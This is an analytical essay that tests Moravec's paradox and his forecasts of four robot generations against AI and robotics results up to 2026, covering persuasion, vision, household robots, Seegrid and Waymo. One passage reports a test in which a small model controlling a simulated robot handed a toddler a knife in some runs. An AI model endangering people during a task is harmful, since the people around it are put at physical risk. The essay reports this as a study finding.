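Machines took longer to reach mathematics than its place in the foothills suggests. After EQP's proof, thirty years passed before AI could help settle the most famous open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists recent achievements that include verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checkable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. It also lists a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams.

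Written conversation came before these proofs. In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that large AI models could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. His editorial, Goldberg (2025), *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, is mainly about why robots had not kept up.

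Persuasion is a harder test of social skill than chatting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

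The AI systems had an advantage in speed and length, which have little to do with social skill. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Much of its lead in social interaction, one of Moravec's peaks, therefore came from recalling and writing down facts quickly, which is closer to the lowlands. The experiments also left out voices and faces, so they covered only part of what Moravec meant by social interaction.

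AI models are still weak at vision. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They found that errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers given by 18 models, and that extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly and that would look absurd to get wrong, so the percentage doesn't describe AI errors in general.

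Another test supports the same conclusion, however. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave three leading models spatial puzzles based on CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, the fewest of the three. Misreading the picture caused 57% of the three models' failures, while clicking or dragging wrongly caused only 7%. The most common single error was misjudging depth, which Moravec's Cart measured by moving its camera from side to side.

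Handling objects is further behind. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test on real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. But performance depends heavily on the task. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose every movement of a robot arm in tasks that require remembering earlier events. It succeeded in 92.1% of trials, compared with 90.5% for people, who used a simpler interface with ready-made skills.

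| Skill | Place in Moravec's landscape | When machines matched or passed people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowlands | About 1950 |
| Chess | Foothills | 1997 |
| Go | Not named | 2016 |
| Written conversation | Peaks, as part of social interaction | By 2025 |
| Contest programming | Not named | 2025 |
| Written persuasion | Peaks, as part of social interaction | 2026 |
| Proving famous conjectures | Foothills | 2026 |
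| Everyday visual perception | Peaks, as part of hand-eye coordination | Close, but not reliably |
| Handling objects | Peaks | Only in some tests |

The two ends of the table fit Moravec's order well, but the middle does not. He ranked social interaction as much harder for machines than theorem proving, but machines learned to converse before they could prove famous conjectures. He also ranked the skills needed for conversation and household chores among the hardest, but conversation came well before chores.

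Robots' abilities have not improved at a steady rate either. Playground compares robot-control programs by their odds of outscoring π0, a leading program from October 2024. For two years the leader's odds doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, though computer prices did not change nearly as abruptly.

### Why conversation came before chores

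Moravec's evolutionary argument can explain part of this mismatch. He treated social interaction as one ancient skill, but reading a face is far older than speaking, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. By his own reasoning, written conversation should be nearly as easy for machines as chess. But it also requires common sense, and in 1991 he estimated that computers were a million times behind people in this area. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no information about bicycles. He expected the fastest progress on such problems to come from building robots that see and move. Chatbots instead acquired a good deal of common sense from text.

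Erdil (2024) refines the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, proposing that a skill is hard for machines to match only if it is old and has also been valuable for survival and reproduction throughout its history. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Age alone is not enough, since animals have communicated for a very long time and computers still exchange information much faster than people do. Being good at communicating was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it, so natural selection did little to improve communication until human culture took off.

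In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience. But human DNA has only about 3 billion letters, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so genes cannot specify the strength of each connection. Erdil concludes that evolution produced a brain that is good at learning, and that the learning itself happens during each lifetime. Moravec had noticed the same mismatch by 1998 and compared the newborn brain to a block of marble that learning carves into shape.

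If people's advantage is that they learn efficiently, a machine may be able to compensate with more examples. This suggests a rival explanation of why chatbots came first: text is plentiful and robot data are scarce. Goldberg estimates that the text and images used to train large models would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year's worth. Robots learn from video matched with the commands sent to their motors, and ordinary internet video doesn't include those commands. People can collect them by steering a robot through a task remotely, but this is slow.

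Both explanations predict that chatbots would come before household robots, so that order doesn't favor either one. Comparing legs with hands is a better test. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any had skillful hands, so an explanation based only on evolutionary age predicts that robots would master hands first. Instead, they mastered walking first. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026) calls laundry "the real test". The availability of training data explains this order well. Goldberg notes that robots can learn to walk or do backflips in simulation, where they can practice easily, but that simulation is unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass.

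More training data also directly improve robots' performance. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior.

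Vision is the best remaining evidence that evolution helps explain which skills are hard for machines. The internet has an enormous number of pictures, yet models still make mistakes that a child would not, such as miscounting the coffee mugs in a picture. A shortage of robot data cannot explain these mistakes. The cause may be that captions rarely mention such details, but then people must learn to see them from something other than captions, which again suggests that evolution gave people a better way to learn.

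Neither explanation easily accounts for the success of language models at controlling robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks without any extra robot training for the test. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 programs trained to control robots. General training can evidently replace some robot data. But on tasks that need precision, Astra succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for the best of the leading robot programs. Playground suspects that developers now train their newest models specifically for robot use, because these models control robots much better than their coding skill predicts. If so, robot data account for some of the recent gains.

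### Has anyone tested the paradox?

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that nobody has tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. A fair test would take a sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for one and hard for the other. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting which songs will be hits. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will fit the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

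This is a good objection to the popular version, but a weaker one to Moravec's flood metaphor. A human-level machine need not do anything that people cannot, so tasks that are hard for both don't affect the forecast. However, Moravec chose the labels on his map by hand, and a different selection could have produced a different order.

Narayanan also denies that the paradox can predict anything. For years people cited computer vision as proof of it, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. He warns that robotics could surprise people in the same way.

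In December 2024, Erdil used a version of the paradox to predict that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Progress in mathematics and programming since then fits this prediction, as does robots' continuing trouble with precise handling. The prediction is one person's short list, and much of it was already plausible in 2024, but it shows that the paradox can produce testable forecasts.

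The original claim about computation holds up only for some kinds of reasoning. Pocket Fritz 4 played grandmaster chess on a phone, but DeepSeek's R1 needs about 4 million MIPS for mathematics problems, somewhat more than the small version of Depth Anything V2 needs to judge distances in video. At least with these programs, open-ended reasoning in words takes about as much computing as seeing in depth. That supports Narayanan's point that reasoning was easy for computers only in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as chess. He suspects that wider reasoning depends on the older parts of the mind and that a machine cannot learn it as a separate skill.

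In January 2026 he still considered AI reasoning in scientific research to be "very much unsolved". AI's progress in mathematics has since made that judgment outdated, but that progress fits one of his explanations. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, which it can't do for a legal argument, so a program can practice on millions of proofs and learn from the results.

### What a single water level hides

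Real systems are often good at one part of a task and very bad at another, whereas Moravec's map places each skill either above water or below it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did best where a robot had to understand words or numbers, and worst where it had to move precisely. The table compares its success rate on each task with that of the best-performing specialized robot program.

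| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot program |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks by spoken or written instruction | 40% | 3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 59% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59% |

A model that can help with research mathematics certainly knows how to play tic-tac-toe, so its score of zero is more likely a failure of perception or movement than of strategy. In one attempt to build a tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. *VICTR* (2026) describes the same gap between understanding a task and physically doing it in a pilot study with two robot arms. Astra always identified the relevant objects and made purposeful progress, but it was worse at the physical work than programs trained for the robot.

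Vision alone is just as uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models got between 4.6% and 27.5% of counting questions right, even as their overall scores improved. A better overall score did not guarantee a better score on every visual skill, and GPT-6 Astra did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving color.

Weak vision can also spoil a skill that a model seems to have mastered in words. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on the same everyday situations, both in writing and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood what was around them. One small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor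 estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

When a machine reaches a skill also depends on how reliable it has to be. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set only if a model answered every variant correctly every time. By that standard, the average fell to 85.8%.

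Reliability matters even more for chores, because a robot has to get many steps right in a row. If a chore takes 20 steps and the robot completes each with a probability of 97%, it finishes the whole chore only

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% of the time.

To finish a 20-step chore 99 times out of 100, a robot would have to complete each step about 99.95% of the time, assuming that mistakes are independent and that it cannot correct them. A robot that notices a mistake can try again, but it first has to see what went wrong. In the *TuringSpace* puzzles that showed models the results of their actions, misreading the picture still caused 85 of 129 failures.

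## Turning computing power into four generations of robots

A household chore takes several skills at once, so Moravec also forecast complete robots, which he called universal robots. These would be mass-produced mobile machines that could do almost any simple chore given the right program, much as a personal computer runs whatever software its owner installs. He expected four generations, each with a more powerful computer, and compared their abilities to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person.

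In 1991 Moravec explained the first three generations using the example of a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he gave each of the four a date, a processing speed and a distinguishing feature, making the descriptions specific enough to test a robot against.

### One dinner, four robots

The lizard-like robot, which Moravec described as having "the personality of a washing machine", follows its Stroganoff program step by step. It can get around a house, including the stairs, and find and handle most everyday objects. It learns only details on the job, such as a new route or the location of the pans. If its elbow hits a cabinet when it chops the beef, it will keep hitting the cabinet until the owner finds it another place to work or the software company sends a fix.

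The mouse-like robot can choose between alternatives at each step, such as chopping with its right hand or its left. Each alternative has a weight, a number that determines how readily the robot chooses it. Some built-in programs detect trouble, such as a collision, and lower the weights of whatever the robot has just done. Others detect good results, such as a job done quickly, and raise them. If the robot has enough collisions while chopping with one hand, it switches to the other. The test for this generation is whether a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen improves over time without new software.

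The monkey-like robot makes most of its mistakes in simulation. It simulates the kitchen, the people in it and itself, and practices cooking the dinner many times, adjusting its weights after each simulated collision. It should then succeed on its first real attempt. It can also learn a task by watching someone do it. Because the simulation includes what people want, the robot can explain its actions. If asked why there are candles on the table, it might answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. The simulation needs much knowledge that cameras cannot supply, such as how hard to turn a tap, and Moravec expected thousands of programmers to work on it.

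The humanlike robot adds a reasoning program that uses the simulation. In Moravec's example, a robot hears that the water is running in the bathtub, adds the flow to its simulated tub, foresees the overflow and goes to turn off the tap. Such a robot can also write its own detailed program from a general request. His Stroganoff example stops at the third generation, but a fourth-generation cook should be able to work out a version without sour cream for a guest who can't eat dairy.

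In the 1993 plan, each generation of robots does for itself roughly what factory supercomputers did for the previous one. The supercomputers do the learning for the lizard-like robot, which carries only the finished results. The mouse-like robot can learn on its own, but the factory tests its reward and punishment programs in simulation because untested ones might make a real robot dangerous. The monkey-like robot has its own simulator on board.

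### A rising computing requirement

The table gives the computing power, in MIPS, that Moravec assigned to each generation. The 1999 and 2008 figures come from the original and updated versions of *Rise of the Robots*, and the 2003 figures from *Robots, After All*.

| Robot | 1993 | 1999 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mouse-like | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
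| Monkey-like | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Humanlike | 3 million | 100 million | 300 million | 100 million |

The book *Robot* has the same final figure as the 1999 article, according to Case's (2000) review, *Progress in Robotics*.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for the simplest robot rose twentyfold in 15 years. In 1993 he thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough because the robot could use its whole computer for driving while it moved and for finding objects once it stopped. High-end desktop computers reached that speed by 1999, about when he had predicted, but no universal robot followed. The 2003 figure is more realistic, since it matches his 1998 estimate for finding objects in clutter. But Moravec reported in 2008 that ordinary desktop computers had passed 10,000 MIPS and that a few had reached 50,000. By then, a lack of the computing power he had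 specified could no longer explain why no universal robot existed.

The robots' animal names only loosely match their computing power. At Moravec's 2003 rate of 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue, a mouse's brain of about 0.4 grams comes to 20,000 MIPS. He gave the mouse-like robot 15 times that. The humanlike robot had less than a third of his estimate for the human brain in 1993 and more than three times his estimate in 2003. He did not explain either difference.

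### Did the later dates slip?

Moravec published two schedules in 2003, one in *Robots, After All* and one in the *Encyclopædia Britannica* article *robotics* (Moravec, 2003). The 1999 column combines the first and last dates in *Rise of the Robots* with the ten-year intervals that Case reports from the book. For *Robots, After All*, each of the last three dates is 2003 plus the number of years Moravec gives.

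| Robot | 1991 | 1999 | 2003, *Britannica* | 2003, *Robots, After All* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 2000–2010 | 2010 | About 2020 | Perhaps 2020 |
| Mouse-like | 2010–2020 | About 2020 | By about 2030 | By about 2033 |
| Monkey-like | 2020–2030 | About 2030 | By 2040 | By about 2043 |
| Humanlike | 2030–2040 | 2040 | Before 2050 | By about 2053 |

Moravec's later forecasts delayed the simplest, lizard-like robot and the humanlike robot by about the same amount. His 1991 dates are ranges, so the comparison has to use the same end of each. Measured from the start of the ranges, the lizard-like robot slipped by 20 years, from 2000 to 2020, and the humanlike robot by about 20, from 2030 to around 2050. Measured from the end, both slipped by about ten years. The human-level date can seem to have stayed near 2040 or 2050 if the comparison mixes the two ends. Every version leaves roughly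 thirty years between the first generation and the last.

Moravec's date for the first generation was already uncertain in 2000. In an October talk titled *Robots* (Moravec, 2000), his slides dated universal robots to 2020. In an article that December, he went back to "perhaps by 2010". The 2008 update of *Rise of the Robots* still has 2010, although its first-generation robot needs four times as much computing power as the one in the original.

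The thirty-year interval is longer than computer prices alone would require. In 2003 personal computers commonly ran at 1,000 MIPS, so reaching the humanlike robot's 300 million MIPS would take about 18 doublings. That meant 2021 at one doubling a year, or 2030 at one every 18 months, but Moravec allowed until about 2053. He usually assumed that software keeps pace with hardware, but the four generations leave decades for people to develop the robots, so he needed another way to estimate how long that would take.

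### Replaying evolution ten million times faster

In the December 2000 article, Moravec compared the largest nervous systems in each period of animal evolution with the memory of large computers, counting one bit per neuron. The last column below divides the years evolution took by the years engineers took. The 2005 entry was a forecast, and ordinary personal computers reached it more than ten years after that date.

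| Neurons, or bits of memory | Animals, millions of years ago | Computers | Speedup since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | 570 | 1940 | |
| 100,000 | 470 | 1955 | 7 million |
| A few million | 370 | 1965 | 10 million |
| Several billion | 220 | 1995 | 5 million |
| 20 billion | 30 | 2000 | 38 million |
| 100 billion | 0 | 2005 | 6 million |

Over the whole period, engineers covered 570 million years of evolution in 65 years, about nine million times as fast as evolution did. Moravec rounded this to ten million. At that rate, engineers cover 100 million years of evolution in a decade, and Case reports that each generation in *Robot* corresponds to an evolutionary stage of about 100 million years. The stages roughly follow the enlargement of the brain stem, cerebellum, midbrain and cerebrum.

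The rates vary widely around the average. By Moravec's figures, large dinosaurs had several billion neurons 220 million years ago, and the largest brains then grew only slowly until the dinosaurs died out. A 100-million-year stage would take less than three years at the fastest rate in the table and 20 years at the slowest.

The comparison also can't supply a date. Moravec acknowledged that matching bits to neurons was arbitrary and that only the slope mattered. Taken literally, the table puts human-level memory in 2005. But if the brain stores one byte per synapse, as he assumed elsewhere, it holds 8,000 times as many bits, which would take 13 more doublings to reach. At the table's rate of about 2.3 years per doubling, that moves the date to about 2035.

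In 2003 he made a simpler calculation from behavior. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains like a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years, so the remaining 350 million years should take

350 million ÷ 200 million × 20 years = 35 years,

or until about 2038. The answer depends on when the robots started. In the 2000 article, Moravec compared the robots of about 1970, including the Stanford Cart, to the first animals with nervous systems, and those of 2000 to guppies. That makes 30 years instead of 20, and the remaining stretch then takes 52 years, until the 2050s. He may have left out the early robots because he was counting "self-contained" ones, and the Cart's computer was in another room.

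The comparison with a guppy was also generous to the robots. Moravec's example was robot soccer, in which teams of small robots chased a bright orange ball across a plain green field. That setting was simplified for the robots, while a guppy has to find food and escape predators in a natural pond.

### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

The calculation assumes, in Moravec's words, that evolutionary time "roughly estimates engineering difficulty". He reasoned that new designs arose in nature at an approximately steady rate, even while brains grew exponentially. A steady engineering effort should then produce exponential growth in robots too, and faster than in evolution, because engineers can study the animals that have already evolved.

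The pace of evolutionary trial and error probably varied greatly along our line of descent. A small worm can reproduce within days, while an ape takes a decade or more, so a million years of worm evolution includes many more trials than a million years of ape evolution. Evolution was also not directed toward intelligence, and other traits may have mattered more for long periods. Engineers who aim directly at intelligence could skip much of that time.

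Reasoning is the clearest problem for the assumption. If engineers work ten million times as fast as evolution, they should need less than four days to reproduce a skill that is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, but Moravec gave the reasoning generation about ten years. He could answer that programs already reasoned well in narrow areas and that the hard part was connecting them to the physical world. A medical program, for example, needs a person to examine the patient and type in the symptoms. That is a sensible argument for putting the humanlike robot last, but it rests on an engineering judgment about how the parts fit together, not on the age of the skill.

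### Robots that pay for their successors

Moravec also made a commercial argument. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he writes that each technical step toward intelligent robots is likely to benefit the people who make, sell and use them. The money made from each useful robot would fund a better one, so nobody would have to finance forty years of research in advance.

In Moravec's plan, a company would start with a basketball-sized "navigation head" covered in cameras, which it could fit to existing industrial vehicles. The potential market in 1999 was 10,000 automated transport vehicles, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklifts. Income and experience from these would lead to a home vacuum cleaner priced at about $1,000. Later models would have arms for dusting and picking things up, then stronger arms and better sensors, until one machine could do most simple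 chores. Customers would notice whatever the robots did badly, which would give competitors a reason to improve it.

Earlier sales gave little support to this plan. Moravec reported in 2003 that the most successful service robot, a mail cart that followed an invisible painted track, had sold about 3,000 units since the late 1970s. Several American companies had made cleaning, transport and security robots in the 1980s, often priced above $50,000, but none sold more than a few dozen in a decade. He blamed the robots' poor reliability and the need for experts to install them. In his experience, customers rejected a robot that got lost after a month of perfect work but would forgive one that had lasted six months. More computing power could help with both problems, so these failures don't refute his argument. But progress was slow at his own company, Seegrid. In 2003 it expected a product in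 about a year, and by late 2007 it had sold its first dozen robots.

A bigger difficulty is that customers pay for clean floors, and a robot may not need much intelligence to clean them. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, Moravec described a vacuum cleaner with twelve cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer that would map the home in three dimensions. iRobot's $200 Roomba caught on instead. It mostly bounced around the room and, by Moravec's account, had a fraction of the wits of a beetle. Its buyers were funding robots, but not the three-dimensional vision that his next step required.

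Moravec's account of evolution contains a possible reply. He wrote in 2000 that simple designs face many competitors, while the most complex design at any time has unexplored territory ahead of it, so a slightly more complex product sometimes succeeds. That makes progress likely in the long run but gives no timescale. He never estimated how many robots a company would have to sell to pay for the next generation, or how long that would take.

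The evolutionary argument also depends on the market, so it doesn't fill this gap. In 1998 Moravec told Hanson that information technology had advanced ten million times faster than evolution only because hundreds of thousands of workers had contributed. Robotics would need a workforce of similar size to keep up that pace, and he expected a commercial robot industry to pay for it. Five years later, he counted only a few dozen small groups working on robots that could find their own way around.

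## Scoring the robot forecasts against robots in use

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He kept the date and the list of chores when he updated the article in 2008. The forecast failed. Nobody sold such a robot in 2010, and as of late 2026 nobody sells one that reliably does all four chores in an ordinary home without a person's help.

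Moravec's forecasts were more accurate for machines that do one job. Around 2003 he predicted on his home page that mass-market utility robots would arrive before 2010. iRobot had sold millions of Roombas by then, so he was right if a robot vacuum cleaner counts as a utility robot.

### Vacuum cleaners that find their way

In *Robots, After All*, Moravec envisioned a vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, clean when everyone was out, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. He expected the navigation hardware, which then cost several thousand dollars, to reach consumer prices within five to ten years, or between 2008 and 2013.

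The first part of Moravec's forecast came true on time. In 2010 Neato Robotics began selling a vacuum cleaner for about $400 that mapped rooms and went back to its dock to recharge. iRobot brought self-emptying vacuums to the mass market in 2018, about five years after the end of the date range Moravec gave.

However, Neato used a small spinning laser that measured distances in a flat plane, not the three-dimensional camera vision that Moravec had worked on for thirty years. He had considered this kind of laser sensor in 2003 and expected its price to fall only slowly from $5,000. Five years later, engineers working with Neato described a version that cost about $30 to build.

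Robot vacuum cleaners are now common. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) reports shipments of 32.72 million home cleaning robots in 2025, including lawn mowers and window and pool cleaners. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, gives a similar figure of almost 34.2 million for consumer robots of all kinds in a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

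The federation surveys a different sample of companies for each report and warns against comparing its reports. It reports that sales rose 37% in 2025, which implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but its previous report, as summarized by Business Wire, put 2024 sales at close to 20 million.

The progression Moravec expected from vacuum cleaners to universal robots has barely begun. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock released a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that can pick up socks, for about $2,600. iRobot, which had sold more than 50 million robots, filed for bankruptcy that December after cheaper competitors took much of its market. Its sales of simple robots had not given it the money or technology to build a universal one.

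### Seegrid and the self-navigating cart

Moravec's other near-term forecast was for workplaces. In 2003 he wrote that robots able to reliably navigate unfamiliar surroundings were "less than a decade away". He expected them to be used in hundreds of thousands of industrial locations, and he had just co-founded Seegrid to build them.

The first product was to be a light cart. A customer would push it once through a building, stopping to name the important places, and could then send it to any of them. Seegrid's first dozen robots, sold by late 2007, were instead heavier "tuggers" that pulled loads through factories and warehouses. A person still had to lead the tugger along a route only once. During that walk, its four stereoscopic cameras recorded the surroundings, and its computer built a chain of three-dimensional grid maps covering a 30-meter-wide tunnel around the route. When the tugger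 later drove the route alone, it compared a few thousand visible patches with these maps about once a second.

The technology worked, but sales were slow. Levin (2015) reports in *Robots Already Are Driving Vehicles for a Supermarket* that twelve years after its founding, Seegrid had sold about 300 machines at $100,000 each. Moravec was still its chief scientist. A manager at the grocery chain Giant Eagle, which used four of the machines, confirmed that a worker had to walk a route with the robot only once.

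Moravec estimated in 2003 that a computer replacing a human driver was worth perhaps $10 an hour. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would have to work 10,000 hours to pay for itself. That would take a little over a year in a factory that never closes, or five years in a business with one shift a day.

By the time Levin wrote, Seegrid had been through bankruptcy. Two lawyers whose firm worked on the case describe it, based on court papers, in Global Restructuring Review's *The Art of the Pre-Pack* (2019). Between 2003 and 2014, Seegrid raised about $61.4 million from investors and borrowed about $45 million more, but its revenue never covered its costs. Its second-largest investor refused to extend the loans or accept a rescue plan, and sued the directors. Seegrid filed for bankruptcy in October 2014 with 41 full-time employees. According to Robohub, a judge approved its reorganization in January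 2015, with Giant Eagle exchanging debt for shares.

The company recovered and raised more money. The Robot Report later put its total funding since 2003 at $107 million. Seegrid (2026) reported having more than 2,500 vehicles at over 200 sites and said they had driven 20 million miles without a recordable safety incident. The vehicles now navigate with lasers as well as cameras.

The forecast for carts was therefore right about the technology, since robots that customers could install themselves were on sale by 2007, well within a decade. But they repeated routes that people had taught them, which is easier than finding a way through an unfamiliar building. Seegrid's 200 sites are a very small share of the market Moravec described. Other companies have sold far more robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts about 117,000 transport and logistics robots sold worldwide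 in 2025. Not all of them navigate freely, and many of the robots in Amazon's warehouses, the best-known fleet, read codes on the floor.

Professional floor-cleaning robots had a similar history. In 2003 one machine could clean an area after a person guided it around the edge. Large chains such as Walmart adopted self-driving scrubbers only in the late 2010s, and by 2024 annual sales of professional cleaning robots had passed 25,000 units.

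### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the strongest evidence that machines can navigate. Moravec gave no date for them in *Rise of the Robots*, but in 2008 he cited two recent contests as signs of dramatic progress. In October 2005, several cars crossed a 132-mile desert course by themselves, and in 2007 several drove for half a day in mock city traffic.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, took another 13 years to offer driverless rides to the general public. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

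These cars still make mistakes. On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued service on city streets.

Moravec thought robots' ability to copy what they learn from one another was a great advantage. The freeway suspension shows that sharing software also carries a risk, because every car may have the same fault and a few cars' mistakes can take a whole fleet off the freeway.

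Waymo succeeded with help that Moravec's household robots would not have. Its cars use detailed maps that the company prepares in advance, and they can ask remote staff for advice. Waymo also raised $16 billion in February 2026 alone, about 150 times what Seegrid had ever raised, by The Robot Report's count. Driving mostly requires avoiding objects rather than handling them, so Waymo's record is weak evidence of how soon a robot will be able to load a dishwasher.

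### Robots that learn from success and failure

In 1999 Moravec expected his second generation of robots, the mouse-like one, around 2020. These robots were to learn from rewards and penalties. This is reinforcement learning, and researchers had it working on real robots before 2020. In a 2018 project called QT-Opt, Google researchers had seven robot arms make more than 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. The robots checked whether they had picked something up, and the result determined the reward. They eventually succeeded in 96% of attempts with objects they had never handled. But QT-Opt taught them only one skill, in a laboratory, over months.

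By 2025 a similar method could improve robots' performance on longer jobs. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, makes vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. For a version called π*0.6, it trained a second network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing a job. The program labeled an action good if it brought the end nearer than expected, and bad otherwise. The company then trained the VLA on the labeled actions and told it to produce good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

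That is close to Moravec's reward and punishment programs, which also rewarded speed. The main difference is that engineers collect the experience, add corrections from human operators and retrain the model on their own computers. Moravec expected a mouse-like robot to improve in its owner's kitchen without engineers' help. No household robot on general sale in 2020 did that, so the 1999 forecast failed. His later dates for the mouse-like robot, around 2030 to 2033, look reachable.

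### Rehearsal in simulation

Moravec expected the third generation of robots, due around 2030, to rehearse their jobs in simulation. This already works for walking. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, describes training thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single graphics chip. They learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the resulting program controlled a real robot.

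Hands have been much harder. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A separate program worked out which turns to make. The real hand completed only 20% of the most difficult scrambles. It usually failed because it dropped the cube.

These examples are only partial evidence for the third generation, because Moravec expected factory supercomputers to do this kind of training even for the lizard-like robot. He expected the monkey-like robot to carry its own simulator and update it as the world around it changed.

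Learned world models come closer to that. These are networks that predict what the robot will see next after a particular movement. In a 2022 project called DayDreamer, a four-legged robot built such a model from its own experience and practiced mostly inside it. It learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, uses a world model to handle objects. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, the program predicts the effects of many possible movements, carries out the best one and plans again. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of trials. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds.

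Moravec expected programmers to supply the simulator's knowledge of objects and people, but language models have acquired much of it from text. A robot connected to one could easily explain why there are candles on the dinner table but might still be unable to handle them reliably. Robots are acquiring some of the reasoning he forecast for the fourth generation before the reliable manipulation he forecast for the first.

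### Tests in unfamiliar homes

A robot that performs a task in its maker's laboratory may be relying partly on what it has learned about that laboratory. Testing it in a home it has never seen is therefore a better way to judge whether it matches Moravec's first generation.

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested an earlier VLA, π0.5, in real homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in sinks, put clothes in laundry baskets and made beds, in jobs that could last 10 to 15 minutes. The company had trained it on about 400 hours of household work by similar robots in around 100 homes, plus a much larger amount of other data. With that many training homes, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. This is encouraging because nobody can collect training data in every customer's home. But the main score gave credit for partly finished jobs, so it doesn't show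 how often the robot finished the whole job.

Figure ran its own test of its humanoids on chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they completed 56% of trials. At that rate, a household that asked for one such chore a day would see a failure every two or three days.

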